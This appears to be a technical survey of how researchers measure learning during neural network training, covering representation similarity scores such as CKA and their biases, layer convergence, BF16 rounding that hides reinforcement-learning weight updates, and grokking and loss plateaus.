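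Two variants of CCA are meant to be more robust. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough directions to explain 99% of the total variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to correlations along directions that account for more of the representation.

Procrustes distance rotates one representation to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. If both tables are first scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, the squared distance lies between 0 and 2. In the example, it is 0 for the rotated checkpoint and 0.27 for the stretched one.

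### Which layers settle first

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10. They used their similarity score to compare each network's layers during training with its layers at the end. Layers near the input generally reached their final representations first, although the very top layers didn't fit this pattern.

They then tested a training method based on this result, which freezes layers one by one, starting from the input. For example, the third layer of a ten-layer network would stop training 30% of the way through. The method saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. This is better evidence than the similarity scores that lower layers can stop learning early.

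Similarity scores alone can't establish that an upper layer learns slowly, because the output of every layer after the first also changes when the layers below it change. Even an upper layer with frozen weights would appear to be learning slowly. To remove the effect of the lower layers, one can take the layer's inputs from the final network, run them through the layer's weights from each earlier checkpoint, and compare the results with the layer's final output.

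In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) applied CKA to Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they measured what the attention and feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream on the last batch of training data, and compared it with the same measurement at the final checkpoint, step 143,000.

A fifth of the way through training, the average score in the largest model was already 0.8 for feed-forward blocks and 0.7 for attention blocks. In the two smallest models it was about 0.5. Earlier layers converged first at every size, and the larger models had higher averages because more of their later layers also converged early.

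Diehl Martinez and colleagues also examined the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. Attention blocks whose matrices used a larger share of the available directions tended to converge earlier. For feed-forward blocks, the correlation between this share and earlier convergence fell from 0.63 in the smallest model to 0.11 in the largest. The researchers stress that these are only correlations, and they didn't test whether raising the rank of a matrix would make its block converge sooner.

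A low score against the final checkpoint means that a small model's representations changed a lot afterwards. Some of that change could have been useless or harmful, so the score doesn't show that the model had learned little by then. The study's starting point was that small models often get worse late in pretraining.

The order in which layers settle also depends on the architecture. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 epochs and used CKA to compare each layer's representations between many pairs of epochs. The layers of a vision transformer changed at about the same times, while those of a ResNet did not. They attribute the transformer's simultaneous changes to its strong residual connections.

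### Tracking individual features

A single similarity score doesn't identify which features two checkpoints share. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* by using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few active features from a larger set. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs and fitted a separate autoencoder, with 960 possible features, to each layer at each sampled epoch.

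The researchers looked for a feature at another layer or epoch in two ways. They applied the original autoencoder to the new representation and checked whether the feature responded to the same images, though this can miss a feature that has rotated. They also searched the other autoencoder's features for the best match, which can miss a feature that the other autoencoder failed to find. Each comparison used a rank correlation across images, and the researchers kept the higher of the two results.

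Features that moved between layers mostly moved towards the input, and mostly early in training. In the regions with the strongest movement, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. At most 4% of the features from any one layer and epoch moved deeper.

Järve and colleagues found that deeper layers stabilized earlier and more strongly than shallow ones. This finding and the apparently opposite one by Raghu and colleagues could both hold, even in the same network, because the two studies define stability differently. Järve and colleagues call a feature stable if it stays near one layer for most of its lifetime, while Raghu and colleagues measured how closely a whole layer resembled its final state. A layer's features can stay in place while the layer as a whole continues to change.

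Järve and colleagues also computed CKA between layer 8 after one epoch and every other layer and epoch. The scores captured the general trend but not the different histories of individual features, some of which stayed in one layer while others spread or moved. Getting this extra detail took about 192 hours on one GPU for the autoencoders and comparisons, even though the model was small. The researchers trained the model only once per dataset and analysed only the vector that the transformer uses for classification. They also stopped training the autoencoders before full convergence, so some features may only seem to appear or disappear.

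### Changes that CKA misses

A good similarity score should respond to changes that affect what a representation can do, and not to other changes. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested scores for both properties using BERT, an older language model.

To test sensitivity, they deleted directions from the last layer's representation, starting with the lowest-variance ones. After each deletion, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the remaining directions. They called a change detectable once its score exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different random seeds.

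| Score | Share of directions deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The full representation gave 80% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. CKA therefore did not detect the loss of more than half of the useful signal.

The reason is that CKA gives each direction a weight proportional to its squared variance. Suppose a layer has 768 directions, ten with variance 100 and the rest with variance 1. The 758 small directions hold 43% of the total variance, but deleting them all leaves CKA at

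√(10 × 100² / (10 × 100² + 758)) = 0.996

The squared Procrustes distance for the same deletion is 0.49, which would be hard to overlook.

PWCCA did worst on the other test. Ding and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random seed, expecting corresponding layers to be similar. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA could distinguish a change of seed from a change in depth of about three layers, while Procrustes distance required a gap of four or five layers.

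In a larger set of comparisons, the researchers checked how well each score's ranking of differences matched differences in accuracy. Procrustes distance did consistently well, but on one set of models no score predicted differences in accuracy on unfamiliar data better than chance. It seems sensible to record Procrustes distance alongside CKA when monitoring a training run, since a change confined to many small directions would show up more clearly in Procrustes distance.

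The score for the whole probe set can also be high when the representations of a few inputs have changed a lot. Kolling and colleagues therefore score each input separately. They compute its dot products with all the inputs in each representation, then take the cosine between the two lists of dot products. In the stretched example, input A scores 1, and B and C each score 0.65. They applied this method to pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, for which CKA typically exceeds 0.9. On average, about 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85, and the two networks' predictions differed most often on images with low scores.

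### Outliers

A few extreme inputs can determine the whole score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derive what happens when some of the inputs in one of two identical representations move far away in a common direction. If a single input moves, the score falls towards

CKA → (1/(n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average squared length) × √d

Here x is the moved input's original centered vector, and d is an estimate of how many directions the representation uses. With 1,000 inputs, a vector x of average length and d = 25, the limit is about 0.005, even though the other 999 inputs have not moved.

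The shift may not affect the network either, because it doesn't change the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues also show that moving two groups of inputs further apart can lower CKA without changing the boundary between them or its margin. In another experiment they trained networks to produce chosen CKA values, high or low, with little effect on the networks' behaviour.

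Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, tested how outliers affect CKA, using 10,000 representations from a vision transformer. They moved 2% of the points in random directions and increased the distance step by step. CKA eventually fell almost to zero, although the other 98% of the points were unchanged.

Their simpler alternative, the triplet similarity index, compares inputs in groups of three, checking whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. The index is the share of triplets for which the result is the same in both representations. If 2% of the inputs move, about 94% (0.98³) of the triplets contain none of them, so the index can't fall below roughly 0.94. For unrelated representations, it is about 0.5, regardless of the number of inputs or activations.

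An input that is extreme at both checkpoints has the opposite effect. Its dot products dominate both lists, so CKA approaches 1 even if every other input has been rearranged. In language models, the first tokens of a text can cause this problem because their norms are very large.

### High scores without learning

Two layers can also get a high similarity score because some of the inputs resemble one another. Similar images tend to produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, even one with random weights. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the first layer of a ResNet and 20 CIFAR-10 images.

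| First layers compared | CKA | CKA after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks randomized with heavy noise | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| A pretrained network and its fine-tuned version | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The correction subtracts from each layer's dot products the multiple of the raw images' dot products that best fits them. It helped mainly in the lower layers. In the fourth of eight blocks, the corrected score distinguished every pair of trained networks from random pairs, while ordinary CKA distinguished none or 28%, depending on how the networks were randomized. In the last four blocks, both scores failed almost completely.

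Before training begins, a lower layer may already closely resemble its final state, just because both states preserve the arrangement of the inputs. This matters for claims about which layers settle first.

Residual connections also raise similarity scores between layers, as in the earlier calculation of effective depth. Raghu and colleagues saw this effect as stripes of high similarity across the layers of their residual network. Comparing only what each block adds to the residual stream, as in the Pythia study, avoids counting the shared stream again at every layer.

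Small probe sets also inflate the score. If the activations at two checkpoints were independent random numbers, the usual estimate of CKA would average about p/(n + p) for n inputs and p activations. For a layer with 4,096 activations, that is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 0.04 with 100,000. Soares and colleagues found that the scores for unrelated data covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 as they varied n and p. Since the bias depends on how many directions a representation actually uses, it can also change during a run and by itself produce a trend in the score.

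A simple check is to shuffle the rows of one table so that each row of X is paired with the wrong row of Y. Any similarity that remains is an artifact. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) did this with 25,000 inputs and a bias-corrected version of CKA, and the score dropped to at most 0.00054. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) cautions that corrections can reduce but not remove the bias of CKA, and often make the estimate noisier.

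*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) sets any similarity score below a high percentile of the shuffled scores to 0 and rescales the rest so that perfect similarity stays at 1. This calibration still needs care if one reports only the highest score among many pairs of layers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that calibrating such a maximum can reverse the trend in similarity with model size, although the representations are the same.

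### Choices to report

A published similarity score is hard to interpret without the following details:

- **Probe set.** Kolling and colleagues found that networks tend to differ more on inputs unlike their training data, so an unfamiliar probe set can make the same two checkpoints look further apart. For language models, the description should also say which token positions were used.
- **Sample size.** This should include the number of activations and any correction for bias. If the researchers averaged scores over small batches, they should give the batch size, because each batch has the bias of a small sample.
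- **Centering.** If we add 10 to the first activation of every input in the earlier example and skip centering, the score for the stretched checkpoint rises from 0.6 to 0.999.
- **Reference checkpoint.** The reference may be the initial, previous or final checkpoint, and the choice can change the apparent order of learning.
- **Baseline.** Repeated runs with different seeds show how much the scores vary by chance, and an untrained network shows how high they are before any learning.

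### How the reference changes the order

Suppose two layers each place three inputs at (2, 0), (−1, s) and (−1, −s), as in the first example. Training changes s from 1 to 1.5 in the lower layer and from 1 to 4 in the upper layer. Halfway through training, s is still 1 in the lower layer but has reached 2 in the upper layer.

| | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of s at the start, halfway and at the end | 1, 1, 1.5 | 1, 2, 4 |
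| CKA, halfway and initial | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| CKA, halfway and final | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| CKA, initial and final | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Comparison with the initial checkpoint shows that the upper layer learns first. The lower layer has done none of its learning yet, but it seems to be ahead when both layers are compared with the final checkpoint. It scores 0.95 to the upper layer's 0.90 because it changes little over the whole of training.

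A layer's similarity to the final checkpoint must be compared with its score at initialization to show how much the layer has progressed. The lower layer's score started at 0.95 and has not risen, while the upper layer's started at 0.49 and has covered 80% of the distance to 1. A plot of similarity to the final checkpoint should therefore always include step 0.

If the reference is instead the previous checkpoint, the scores show when a layer is changing fastest. In the second half of training, they are 0.95 for the lower layer and 0.90 for the upper one, so the upper layer is still changing more. These scores depend on the interval between checkpoints, and they tend to rise when the learning rate falls. They also don't show whether a layer is progressing steadily or moving back and forth.

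Sharon and Dar kept the learning rate constant and plotted the scores for all pairs of epochs instead of choosing one reference. Once convolutional networks trained with Adam had fitted their training data perfectly, their first layer was more similar to its random initial state than to its state at the earlier epochs with the best test performance. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would miss the change in between and conclude that this layer had learned less than it had.

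Each checkpoint can also be compared with the final checkpoint of a run with a different seed. Soares and colleagues compared a vision transformer at each epoch with its own final state and with that of a separately initialized network, averaging over five runs. By the triplet index, similarity to the model's own final state rose from near the 0.5 expected by chance to 1. Similarity to the other network also rose but stayed below 1. The second comparison excludes resemblance due only to shared initial weights, so a rise in it is better evidence that the layer is learning something determined by the task and data.

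## Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning: weight changes lost in rounding

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model writes answers, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. This can greatly improve a model's mathematics or coding, yet most of its weights look the same afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints from before and after this training. Across seven algorithms and ten models, only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on supplied answers, changed 85% to 94%.

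A weight counted as changed if its values in the two checkpoints differed by more than 0.00001, so the test applies to the accumulated update. The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over nearly all the matrices, and only the normalization layers stayed almost unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well as the originals, and more than 90% of their weights matched the originals' within the same tolerance. The researchers concluded that the other weights play little part in training. All these models were stored in a 16-bit number format called BF16, and rounding in that format may also explain why those weights could be left out.

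### How BF16 hides a small change

BF16 is the usual format for the forward pass in large language models. It uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The seven fraction bits allow only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, and a weight has to move about half that distance before it rounds to a different value.

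Relative to the weight, this threshold lies between 1/512 and 1/256. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, use 1/256 as a rule of thumb. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.000078. If each training step moves the weight by 0.000003, a typical amount in reinforcement learning, it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. (For a weight that starts exactly on the nearest BF16 value, the number is 21.)

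The small steps add up because the optimizer normally keeps a master copy of the weights in a more precise 32-bit format (FP32). Each step updates the master copy, and the program then makes a copy rounded to BF16 for the next forward pass. Without a master copy, steps that rounding removes can't accumulate. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports this problem in vision-language-action models, which control robots.

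### Dense gradients, few visible changes

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, but about 99% of the weights kept the same BF16 value. The share of unchanged weights stayed above 98% at every one of the 400 steps. By the 1/256 rule, an update of 0.000003 is likely to change only weights smaller than about 0.0008, and 95% to 98% of the weights in these models are larger than that.

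Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared several number formats in the same training run of a 30-billion-parameter model. Between one transfer of weights to the answer-generating machines and the next, the share of weights that changed was:

- 99.5% in FP32
- 2.4% in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more bits for the digits than BF16
- 0.6% in BF16
- 0.07% in FP8, an 8-bit format

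The forward pass uses only the rounded weights, so a change that rounding removes has no effect on the hidden representations until later steps add enough to change the rounded value. A log of the master copy would show nearly every weight changing, although most of those changes would not yet affect the network's computations. Because most BF16 values stay the same, both groups save bandwidth by sending only the changed ones to the machines that generate answers.

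The one-step figure of 1% is compatible with the accumulated figure of 5% to 30% because many of the changes happen to weights that have changed before. If each step changed a different 1% of the weights, all of them would have changed after 100 steps. By the tenth transfer, about 72% of the positions that changed in a typical matrix had changed before. If 0.6% of positions changed at random each time, we would expect about 6%.

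Hu and colleagues interpret this as a persistent set of frequently updated weights. Rounding alone could produce much of the pattern, since small weights need only small changes to round to a different BF16 value, and a weight near the midpoint between two BF16 values can flip back and forth.

### Choosing a threshold

The share of changed weights also depends on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their count with stricter tolerances, and the effect varied greatly between models:

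| Model and algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

In the first model, the stricter test raises the share of changed weights from 19% to 48%. A fixed tolerance misses changes in small weights because BF16 values are closer together near zero. If a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, it passes more than 100 BF16 values but still counts as unchanged under a tolerance of 0.00001.

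*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a tolerance of 0.1% of the weight's size. Neighbouring BF16 values always differ by more than that, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds of training still differ under the stricter test, but the figure of 5% to 30% of weights changed is too low for several newer models.

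For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, Zhu and colleagues found 53.8% of the weights unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 and found 77.4%. The tolerance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For weights larger than about 0.002, any change in the BF16 value exceeds 0.00001 and so counts under both tests, and Miahi and Belilovsky found that 95% of the weights in a related Qwen model of the same size were larger than 0.0016. Zhu's and Wu's groups may also have loaded or converted the files differently, so papers should report the number format as well as the tolerance.

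### Rounding or a bias in which weights move?

Researchers disagree about why so many weights look unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues mainly credit the training data, arguing that a model needs to change less when it learns from answers it already considers likely, such as those it wrote itself. In one of their comparisons, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. In another, preference training (DPO) on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. But many of these comparisons use public checkpoints whose training settings were not always available, so the data may not be the only difference.

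Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the effect to rounding and small learning rates. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to large updates, and in their runs learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. Stable training therefore required rates so small that rounding hid most single-step weight changes. The gradients were dense, which is strong evidence against the idea that most weights receive no training signal.

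Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding hides small changes, but argue that it only makes visible an underlying bias in which weights change. In their account, reinforcement learning keeps each update small, and the structure of the pretrained model directs the update towards particular weights. Rounding then hides the weaker changes to other weights. They point out that common training software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, so small steps in a consistent direction would eventually add up to a visible change.

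For evidence, they compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one attention block, about 58% of the positions that changed in either of two runs changed in both. Choosing positions at random would give about 43%. The changed positions also formed stripes along rows and columns.

In another test, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's attention matrices without changing its outputs, then trained it. The overlap between its weight updates and those of an ordinary run fell to chance level in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others. They conclude that the model's structure steers the updates.

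Some of this would happen without any such steering. An update is more likely to survive rounding if the weight is small, so the same small weights would tend to change in every run. Rotating a matrix changes which of its entries are small, so this explanation also predicts that rotation would destroy the overlap. The stripes are harder to explain this way, unless whole rows or columns contain unusually small weights. A cleaner test would compare the 32-bit updates of weights that start at the same size.

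Two runs that change overlapping sets of weights may still have learned different things. Wu and colleagues found that the weight updates of DeepScaleR and another model trained from the same starting point were almost perpendicular in every layer.

Zhu and colleagues found better support for the bias in an experiment that didn't rely on counting changed weights. They identified "principal" weights, the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. Training only the principal weights, half of the total, gave the slowest progress. Training only weights that were small or not principal, about 70% of the total, closely followed the full run and reached similar accuracy. Many principal weights are large, so rounding could also have held them back, but with a master copy it should delay their changes rather than prevent them.

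The two explanations are easier to reconcile if we consider single steps and whole runs separately. Suppose a weight of 0.02 receives 1,000 steps of 0.000001, the learning rate Zhu and colleagues used. If all the steps have the same sign, the weight moves by 0.001 and its BF16 value changes several times. If the signs are random, the weight typically ends up about √1,000 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.00003 from where it started, which is too little to change the stored value. Rounding can therefore hide almost any single step, but a weight that still looks unchanged after a long run probably wasn't pushed consistently in one direction.

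This also makes the retraining experiment less surprising, because freezing a weight whose stored value would never have changed doesn't affect the forward pass.

### Training in full precision

The most direct test of the role of rounding is to train without BF16. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 32-bit weights, and it reached the same performance with almost all of its weights changed. Zhu and colleagues eliminated most of the unchanged weights by raising the learning rate, which made more changes large enough to survive rounding. Reinforcement learning therefore does not need sparse updates to work, though neither test rules out a bias in how far different weights move.

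The result also weakens a popular explanation for why reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues found this advantage even when both methods reach the same accuracy on the new task. Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested that it might arise because reinforcement learning changes fewer weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested several predictors of forgetting, including the size and sparsity of the weight update and the size of the activation change. The best predictor was how far the output probabilities moved on the new task, measured by the KL divergence between the base and tuned models. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. When they designed supervised training data to keep the divergence as low as possible in the image experiment,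 the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

### What hidden representations show

A small share of changed weights doesn't imply a small change in a layer's output. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, with weights near 0.02, and one step raises every weight by 0.000003. In full precision, the output rises by 0.0123. In BF16, if the master weights are spread evenly between rounding thresholds, about 101 of them cross a threshold, and their BF16 values each jump by 0.000122. The output again rises by about 0.0123, although only 2.5% of the BF16 weights have changed.

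The Frobenius norm of the visible update is about six times that of the intended one, because a few large jumps have a larger sum of squares than many small steps with the same total. Counting the BF16 weights that changed therefore understates the size of this step, while taking the norm of their differences overstates it.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that the accumulated updates had almost full rank. But rounding also leaves only scattered changes, which can make even a rank-one update nearly full-rank.

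Researchers measure how tuning changes representations by running the base and tuned models on a fixed probe set. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) pauses training every 400 examples and computes the cosine similarity between old and new activations at three layers, using 100 held-out examples per task.

Some studies instead compare average representations. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the distance between the average representations of the base and tuned models. Its method usually kept this distance smaller than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did. But if the representations of half the inputs move one way and the rest move the opposite way by the same amount, the average stays the same even though every representation has changed.

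A shift shared by all inputs appears in full in the average activation difference but does not affect CKA. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes such shifts in 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as teaching them false facts about baking. The researchers ran each model and its base on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the middle-layer activation differences separately for each of the first five tokens.

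They then converted these average differences into words, which often revealed the topic of the training data. Adding a scaled-up difference to the tuned model's activations made it write text resembling that data. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the tuning as one that could only chat with the models.

Removing the shift made the models do worse on their tuning data and better on unrelated text, so the shift affected behaviour. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the tuning data mostly eliminated the shift. The finding may therefore apply mainly to narrow tuning, and the researchers warn against treating these models as typical.

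In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. They trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on activations from all the checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. The largest change in any feature's average activation rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. Only about ten features changed substantially, and those that grew stronger mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of mathematical expressions.

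To test whether these features mattered, the researchers added the strengthened ones to the base model's activations at layer 27:

| | Base model | Base model with added features | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Required answer markers present | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored the format, so most of the early gain came from formatting answers so that the grader could read them. Reasoning improved later, when format-independent accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% over another 2,000 training steps.

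Du and colleagues describe the change as an edit concentrated near the output. Adding features at layer 27 was enough to reproduce the formatting effect, but the layer measurements don't show that the late layers learned the most, because they don't separate each layer's own change from the change it inherits from earlier layers. Mukherjee and colleagues also found similar shares of changed weights throughout their models.

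### Inferring a shallow edit from weight norms

Other researchers use only the weights to judge how deep a change goes. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to score better on a measure of how well a tutor adapts to each learner. They used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds a low-rank update to each matrix. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on the cases they targeted, but trained educators' ratings fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. The tuned model had learned to repeat the same choices in every activity.

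The researchers then computed the Frobenius norm of each matrix's accumulated update. The output matrix accounted for 75% to 93% of the total squared norm, and its update per weight was 18 to 30 times larger than that of any transformer block. They had decided in advance to interpret this pattern as a shallow edit, and they concluded that the tuning had rewritten the output stage without reshaping the model's computation.

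The squared norm makes the blocks look less important than they may be. In the version where the output matrix held 89% of the squared norm, the 64 blocks shared the other 11%, so the norm of each block's update was about 4% of the output matrix's. If updates of equal norm had equal effects on the token scores, the blocks' combined effect would be nearly three times the output matrix's if they all pushed in the same direction, and about a third of it if they pushed in unrelated directions. The real effects could be quite different, because they depend on how each update acts on its inputs and on what later layers do with the result.

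In the targeted cases, 748 of the model's 750 descriptions were copied word for word from a bank of 100 training phrases. This fits the shallow reading, but changes inside the blocks could also make a model repeat memorized phrases, so the copying doesn't show where the edit took place.

To support the inference, the researchers would need to measure the hidden representations that enter the output matrix in the base and tuned models on the same text. They could also swap the two models' output matrices. If the edit is confined to the output stage, the repetitive choices should appear in whichever model has the tuned matrix.

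## Learning while the loss is flat: grokking and plateaus

Some networks fit their training data early but learn to handle new examples only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. In between, the training loss is close to zero and accuracy on examples held out of training stays poor. Neither curve shows whether the network is still learning, so someone deciding whether to continue the run needs another measurement.

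The standard example is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with one attention block to add numbers modulo 117, on 20% of the 117² = 13,689 possible sums. Training accuracy was usually perfect or nearly perfect within the first 1,000 of a million steps. A network can reach that accuracy by memorizing about 2,700 answers, but it needs a general method to get the remaining sums right.

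A common explanation of grokking is that the network switches from lazy training to feature learning. In *Disentangling Rich Dynamics from Feature Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) looked for that switch using a score that doesn't depend on accuracy. The score compares the last hidden layer's features with the smallest set that could produce the network's current output. It is 0 if the layer has only that set and approaches 1 if it has many other features. In a transformer learning modular division, the score indicated lazy training at step 200, before grokking, and feature learning at step 3,000, after it. Two checkpoints can't show whether the features changed before the accuracy rose or along with it.

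### Two measures of feature change

Lyle and colleagues track features throughout training with two measures. For the first, put the layer's outputs on n inputs into a matrix F_t, with one row per input, and compute

C_t = F_t F_tᵀ / ‖F_t‖²

The normalized feature covariance C_t contains the dot product of the features for every pair of inputs at step t, divided by the overall size of the features. The measure is the norm of the difference between C_t and C_(t+T), where T is the number of steps between the two measurements. Like CKA, it ignores rotations and uniform rescaling, but it does not center the features, so a shift shared by all inputs counts as a change.

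The second measure is how much of the activation pattern changes between the two readings. The activation pattern is a table that records whether each unit's output is positive for each input. In the example below, a layer with two units initially outputs (1, 0) for input A and (0, 1) for input B.

| Later state | Input A | Input B | Change in covariance | Entries flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units doubled | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 of 4 |
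| First unit tripled | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.57 | 0 of 4 |
| Units swapped | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 4 of 4 |

Each measure misses a change that the other detects. Both include change that the layer inherits from earlier layers.

### Inducing grokking with a higher learning rate

Lyle and colleagues argue that features change when the effective learning rate is high enough. Under Adam, the effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights, so it plays the same role as the relative weight update. They trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, both with the weight norm free to vary and with the weights periodically rescaled to their original norm.

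The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently across random seeds. Without rescaling, the networks needed strong weight decay to do so. Grokking therefore does not require a falling weight norm, and weight decay may help mainly by making each update larger relative to the weights.

A high effective learning rate isn't always enough for a network to generalize. When Lyle and colleagues added normalization layers, the rescaled networks failed to generalize. Normalization had made the inputs to the attention block much larger, which concentrated attention on a few positions and made it hard to train. Applying weight decay to the normalization layers' multipliers solved the problem. They conclude that features must change and that training must also be able to reach a solution that generalizes. Otherwise, a network can move from one bad set of features to another.

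They then tested whether they could cause grokking. They trained networks at a learning rate too low for grokking, then "re-warmed" them by raising the rate sharply and letting it decay again. Raising the rate to 0.01 changed the activation patterns and produced grokking, even after several hundred thousand steps. Raising it to 0.001 did neither. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in an ordinary run, although a higher learning rate changes more than the features.

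Re-warming also helped when the training data changed. An image classifier trained first on part of a dataset often ends up less accurate than one trained on all of it from the start. Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. With re-warming and a constrained weight norm, the networks reached the same final accuracy regardless of the initial share.

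Networks with unconstrained weights went through the same learning-rate cycle and had update norms similar to those of the constrained networks, but their features changed notably less in the second phase by both measures. The difference would not have shown up in a log of absolute update norms, because the weights had grown in the first phase.

Results were more mixed on Atari games, where repeatedly raising the learning rate improved some agents and destabilized others. In the setting with more frequent updates, cycling the learning rate ten times and then holding it constant worked better than cycling throughout or never cycling.

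### A plateau in the training loss

In grokking, the training loss is already near zero, so it provides little information about further learning. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026) studies a different case, in which the training loss stalls well above zero while the network continues to learn useful features.

The optimizer causes this. Kumar uses an idealized version of Muon whose update, called a polar update, has singular values that all equal the learning rate. If the gradient has 50 independent directions, the update's Frobenius norm is √50, or about 7.1, times the learning rate, however small the gradient is. Because the updates never shrink, the network can overshoot the minimum in one direction at every step.

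A two-weight example shows how learning can continue while the loss is nearly flat. Let a and b be the errors in the two weights, and let the loss be a² + 0.001b². Each step has length 0.3 and points against the gradient. Once a reaches 0.15, it alternates between about 0.15 and −0.15, so it keeps contributing about 0.0225 to the loss. Meanwhile, b shrinks by about 0.2% per step. Over 1,000 steps, b falls from 1 to 0.14, but the loss drops by only 4%.

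Kumar looked for the same effect in networks that learn to imitate a known "teacher" network. In one group of experiments, the inputs had 100 dimensions and the student had 50 hidden units. The teacher's output depended on only 4 to 20 directions in the input space. The student's output weights were fixed, so it could improve only by changing its hidden layer.

Kumar measured what the student had learned by computing how its output responds to small changes in each input and finding the input directions that affected the output most on average. The alignment score is the squared cosine of the largest angle between the student's main directions and the teacher's. It is 1 if the student has found every teacher direction and 0 if it has missed at least one completely.

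After a short transient, the loss alternated between higher and lower values for thousands of steps. In the examples Kumar plots, the loss averaged over each pair of steps stayed nearly constant or rose. Alignment was still increasing in the second half of training in 29 of 33 configurations and had settled by then in the other four. In three of the harder configurations, alignment ended below 0.2, so the student never learned the weakest direction.

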